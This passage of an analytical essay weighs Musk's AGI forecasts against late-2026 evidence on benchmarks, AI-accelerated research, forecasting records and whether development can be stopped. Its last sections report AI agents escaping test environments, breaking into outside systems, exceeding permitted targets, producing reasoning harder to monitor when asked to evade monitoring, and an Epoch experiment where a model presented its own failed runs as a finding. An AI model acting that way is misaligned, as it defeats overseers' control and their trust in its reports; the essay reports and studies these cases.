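Other measures are also growing less than tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It also finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, or a little over threefold a year, since Musk's company opened Colossus 1 in August 2024. The most favourable recent figure is for the capacity to run AI agents, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. The estimate combines chip sales with an index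 of chip performance, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The software half of Musk's argument holds up better. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance had fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that fall, so one cannot simply multiply it by the growth in chips. The fall is also in the cost of things AI could already do, while Musk was forecasting new abilities.

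Musk's error about hardware could explain much of the missed deadline. Tenfold growth a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025 would have meant more than a fiftyfold increase. At Epoch's rate, the same increase would take over four years, until the second half of 2028. That is close to the latest date Musk now gives for AI to surpass humans in all fields, but the match may well be chance, since hardware was only part of his argument.

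The condition about electricity does not excuse the failed forecast, because by Musk's own account the shortage had not yet begun when the 2025 deadline passed. At Davos he called power the limiting factor for AI, and said that chip production was rising exponentially while the electricity supply grew by a few per cent a year. But he expected that there would be more chips than could be powered "very soon, maybe even later this year".

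### Money as a motive

Marcus writes that Musk's projections miss "invariably in the same self-serving drive-up-his-stock direction", and that Musk has no reason to stop making them while they raise his share prices and the press doesn't challenge them.

Musk had money at stake. When he spoke to Tangen, he was trying to persuade investors to value xAI at $18 billion, according to Morris (2024) in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. By the Riyadh conference six months later, xAI was in talks at about $40 billion, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. In March 2026 Musk promised AGI from Tesla as well, and in June SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, sold shares to the public. But he raises money so often that almost any forecast would fall close to a funding round, so the timing is weak evidence that he made the forecasts to attract investors. A wish to promote xAI also can't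 explain his forecasts of 2017 and 2020, which he made years before founding it, though Tesla could still have gained from them. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, argued that talk of imminent AGI might divert attention from the faults of Tesla's self-driving software.

An optimistic temperament would produce the same pattern. Musk has called himself "pathologically optimistic", and he closed his Davos interview by saying it was better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right". His forecasts alone cannot show whether he adjusts his dates to appeal to investors or believes them each time.

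Marcus has tried to find out by offering bets. In 2022 he staked $100,000 against AGI by 2029, and others, beginning with the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa, raised the total to $500,000. AI would have to pass at least three of five tests:

- follow the plot and characters of a film
- do the same for a novel
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
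- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk never replied. Marcus says he offered a million dollars against the April 2024 forecast and again against the August 2026 one, and heard nothing either time. Musk's silence is weak evidence of what he believes, because Wadhwa and Marcus called even half a million "chump change" for him, and a million means even less to him since he briefly became the world's first trillionaire in June 2026. The list of tests was the more useful part of the offer, because Musk has never defined AGI in terms that others could check.

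A motive is a reason to discount Musk's word, but even a proven one would not disprove his forecast that AI will be able to do anything digital by the end of 2027. Musk also sometimes says things that hurt his own products. In November 2026 he conceded that his company's unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as its rival Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, International Business Times UK reported that month. In July he had called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model, but faster", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The concession is evidence against the idea that he only talks up his shares. It did him little harm, however, since users would soon have compared the two models, and he also promised that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

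## How the claims stand in December 2026

Musk's motives don't affect whether he was right. His sentence could mean four things: that AI is about to surpass humans, that it is starting to improve itself, that the future has become unpredictable, or that nobody can stop the process. There is far more evidence about each of these now than there was in February 2025.

### Surpassing humans

AI has overtaken people most clearly in mathematics. In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It took 88 hours, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). In November AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent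 of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The work of multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers would therefore grow as n to the power 2.25, whereas many researchers had expected n squared.

AI also does very well on some tests designed to be hard for it. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems with known answers, while ARC-AGI-3 measures whether an AI can learn to solve unfamiliar puzzles. Live Science gave the best ARC-AGI score in late July as 30.2%, against nearly 100% for people. By September that figure was out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model it released that month, has these scores for the new model and its predecessor:

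| Test | Kind of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar puzzles | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Work on a computer | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | Data analysis | 30.5% | 40.9% |

Astra did much worse on the tests that resemble office work. To study this gap, Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own staff's tasks in October, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the results by the criteria it applies to its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable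 5.1, averaged 65%.

A model that scores 65% may have met the easier criteria, so the score does not mean it is two-thirds of the way to replacing an employee. Fable, for instance, had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a graphic too cluttered to read easily. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 reached 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's did not change. The failure on every task slightly understates what the models can do, because Epoch drops tasks that AI has mastered. It had already removed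 a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do at the first attempt.

These results are evidence against Musk's Davos forecast that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, but they do not settle it. The deadline is more than three weeks away, and "smarter" need not mean better at every job, since a brilliant mathematician might also fail to design a graphic to Epoch's standard. The results are more relevant to Musk's stricter forecast that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

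### Marcus's ten tasks

Gary Marcus offered a broader test in August 2026, in his reply to Musk and Altman. He took it from a bet he had made about 18 months earlier with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The ten tasks, in shortened form, are:

- follow a new film, including its twists and the characters' motives
- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything
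- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

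Four of the ten tasks, those on films, novels, code and proofs, come from the bet that Musk ignored in 2022. Marcus wrote that current AI could do "no more than two" of the ten.

That count looks low by December. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also suggests the count is too low. OpenAI's November proof about matrix multiplication came with a computer-checked version of the exponent, though Marcus asks for a system that can convert any proof into computer-checkable form. The solution of a Millennium Prize problem is a discovery of the highest rank, but Marcus wants one that changes how scientists think. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new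 fields of mathematics.

The evidence that models can do the other tasks is weaker. OpenAI quotes a legal software company that praises Astra for spotting unsupported assumptions, but this is an endorsement in a product launch. Astra still scored 4.2% on the company's internal hallucination benchmark, where a perfect score is zero, and Marcus's biographies must contain no invented facts. Models cannot yet write a short research article to Epoch's standard, so prize-winning books and screenplays seem a long way off.

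Marcus also pointed to employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. This is weaker evidence than the task results, since companies hire for many reasons, but it fits Epoch's results because somebody has to find and correct the third of the work that the model got wrong.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that in November the management scholar Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" is a fair description, because AI now outdoes nearly everyone at solving well-defined problems but, more than 21 months after Musk's post, has yet to surpass people at practically every intellectual task.

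### AI improving itself

Programmers in AI laboratories were already using AI to write code when Musk posted his claim, and AI has since taken over much more of the laboratories' research. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which rates the company's own research on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, was leading about 26% of the work by August. "Leading" means roughly that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

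The figure had been below 1% in February, according to a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In August, Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work but did none of it with full autonomy. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its records and internal messages of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, so Claude was rating its own contribution. Claude's share of tasks can also rise quickly while people still make the few decisions that everything else depends on.

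Patel reports that the 10% of OpenAI researchers who used AI most increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day in early summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. OpenAI's figures show how useful the researchers expected the agents to be, but they do not measure what the agents produced.

The best evidence on results comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. On a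 simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

Both numbers are uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other laboratories. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

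Jon Crowcroft objects that people have always used tools to make better tools, and cites compilers, debuggers and optimisers as examples in computing. Programmers do use compilers, which turn their instructions into code that a machine can run, to write better compilers, but no compiler has ever led a quarter of a laboratory's research. Crowcroft told Live Science that the point at which AI improves mainly by coding and optimising itself was "certainly a thing slowly arriving". If Anthropic's figures are even roughly right, the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months was not slow.

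Crowcroft's comparison is stronger against a runaway. A compiler speeds programmers up once, and the gain does not grow by itself. METR's doubling could be the same kind of gain. One measurement of a doubled pace cannot show whether AI research meets Yudkowsky's condition for a runaway, which is that each improvement triggers more than one other.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, boldly extrapolates in the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that superintelligence is less than a year away if the acceleration compounds. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at twice the best sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. The company said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. According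 to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further.

Epoch's work test did reveal a possible bottleneck. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A laboratory that didn't correct such mistakes would be using false results to improve its AI. Hong and colleagues also found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments.

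Patel gives a reason to expect the bottleneck to matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want new concepts, whereas AI laboratories mostly want any recipe that makes a model cheaper to train or more capable, and they can test each one by experiment. AI is very good at persistent trial and error, which is therefore worth more in AI research. This argument is persuasive for small, quick experiments but less so for the largest training runs, which cost too much for a laboratory to try many variants.

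On this reading, Musk's claim has held up well. METR's baseline for the earlier pace covers March 2024 to October 2025, so the acceleration came after his post, which fits the idea that AI was only starting to improve itself when he wrote it. It is not yet known whether AI can keep improving itself without people.

### Whether the future has become unpredictable

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd published *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Nearly everybody had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political events, were furthest off. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate progress, and only slightly. What they predicted for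 the next six months usually took six to 18 months.

Forecasters made their biggest errors about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize ones was about 2054. AI did so in 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but gave it only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

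These mistakes were large, but nearly all were in the same direction, which suggests a fault that forecasters can correct rather than Vinge's horizon past which people cannot see. Todd identifies two faults in his own work. He had assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might fall back to the older, slower trend. He had also misjudged how scores rise. When a model's score keeps doubling, going from 2% to 4% is the same size step as going from 10% to 20%, so a test can seem far beyond AI until shortly before AI masters it. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

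Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or total economic output by December 2026. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that many readers found alarmingly fast, has been one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted.

Todd's rule for company leaders concerns predictions about the next six months, but it can also be applied to Musk's longer ones. In April 2024 Musk expected AI to surpass any one human by the end of 2025, nearly 21 months away. Multiplying that time by one to three gives a date between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2029. Musk's own date has passed without the prediction coming true, but a forecaster who had used the whole range would not yet be wrong.

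Experts still disagree widely about how fast AI will advance. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in November he announced that he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50%.

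Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research on a fixed stock of computer chips. Kokotajlo thinks the research will more likely than not be fully automated in 2027, and expects that this would speed it up a great deal and quickly remove AI's remaining weaknesses. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be very confident that the feedback would continue for long enough. METR's estimate does little to settle this, because it covers less than a year of acceleration at a company whose computing power was also growing.

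The gap between 2027 and 2040 is wide, but earlier forecasts were further apart. In the survey that prompted Musk's first dated forecast in 2017, Asian and North American researchers gave average dates 44 years apart. Erdil also makes specific predictions for 2027, including AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The claim that the future had become unpredictable is therefore false for the period since Musk's post. Forecasters did badly in that period, but those who paid attention to the recent trend did better.

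### Whether anyone can still stop it

Several AI models got out of their test environments in 2026, including the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into outside organisations' systems during security evaluations, and other companies reported similar cases. Experts cited by Live Science say the models were trying to complete their assigned tasks as efficiently as possible.

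Crowcroft blames the people in charge for the Hugging Face attack. He told Live Science that it resulted from "incompetence on both sides", because engineers have long known how to seal off a test system. His own group built one that lets researchers work on confidential health data behind two firewalls. Marcus adds that a person at OpenAI started the test with the usual safeguards switched off, and that a physical firewall would have prevented the attack. They are probably right that better engineering would have contained these models, but this is less reassuring about control in practice, because it depends on companies taking precautions that several of the most advanced ones did not take.

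OpenAI has since built a test based on the attack, which gives a model a very hard or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its permitted target. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But when OpenAI asked the models to evade monitoring, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so the company's staff may have more trouble noticing if a later model misbehaves.

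People also rely on AI to supervise other AI. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of the more than a billion decisions its agents made in August, which comes to over 20,000. A second system flags about 100,000 conversations a week after the fact and passes only the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers.

A company can also stop its own most advanced work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It can now cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, as it explained in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. If Musk meant in February 2025 that nobody would be able to switch off an advanced AI system, he was wrong.

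Stopping the whole industry would be harder than pausing one company. OpenAI's pause did not halt its rival Anthropic. METR's staff were examining Anthropic during the same weeks and found its models improving at about twice their former pace. A longer pause might only have made OpenAI lose its lead. Vinge's argument that competition would defeat any ban applies to this kind of situation.

Some of the competitors now say they want to slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate the pace of frontier development. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wants a pause in work on new algorithms until security and alignment have caught up. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that the current path leads within a year to superintelligence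 powerful enough to overthrow the government. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about dates, but both think that a global treaty may be necessary and that hostility towards China makes one harder to reach.

No group of governments or companies has yet tried to halt frontier AI development everywhere. Until one does, the claim that the industry as a whole can no longer be stopped remains unproven. A failed attempt would be the first direct evidence for it.
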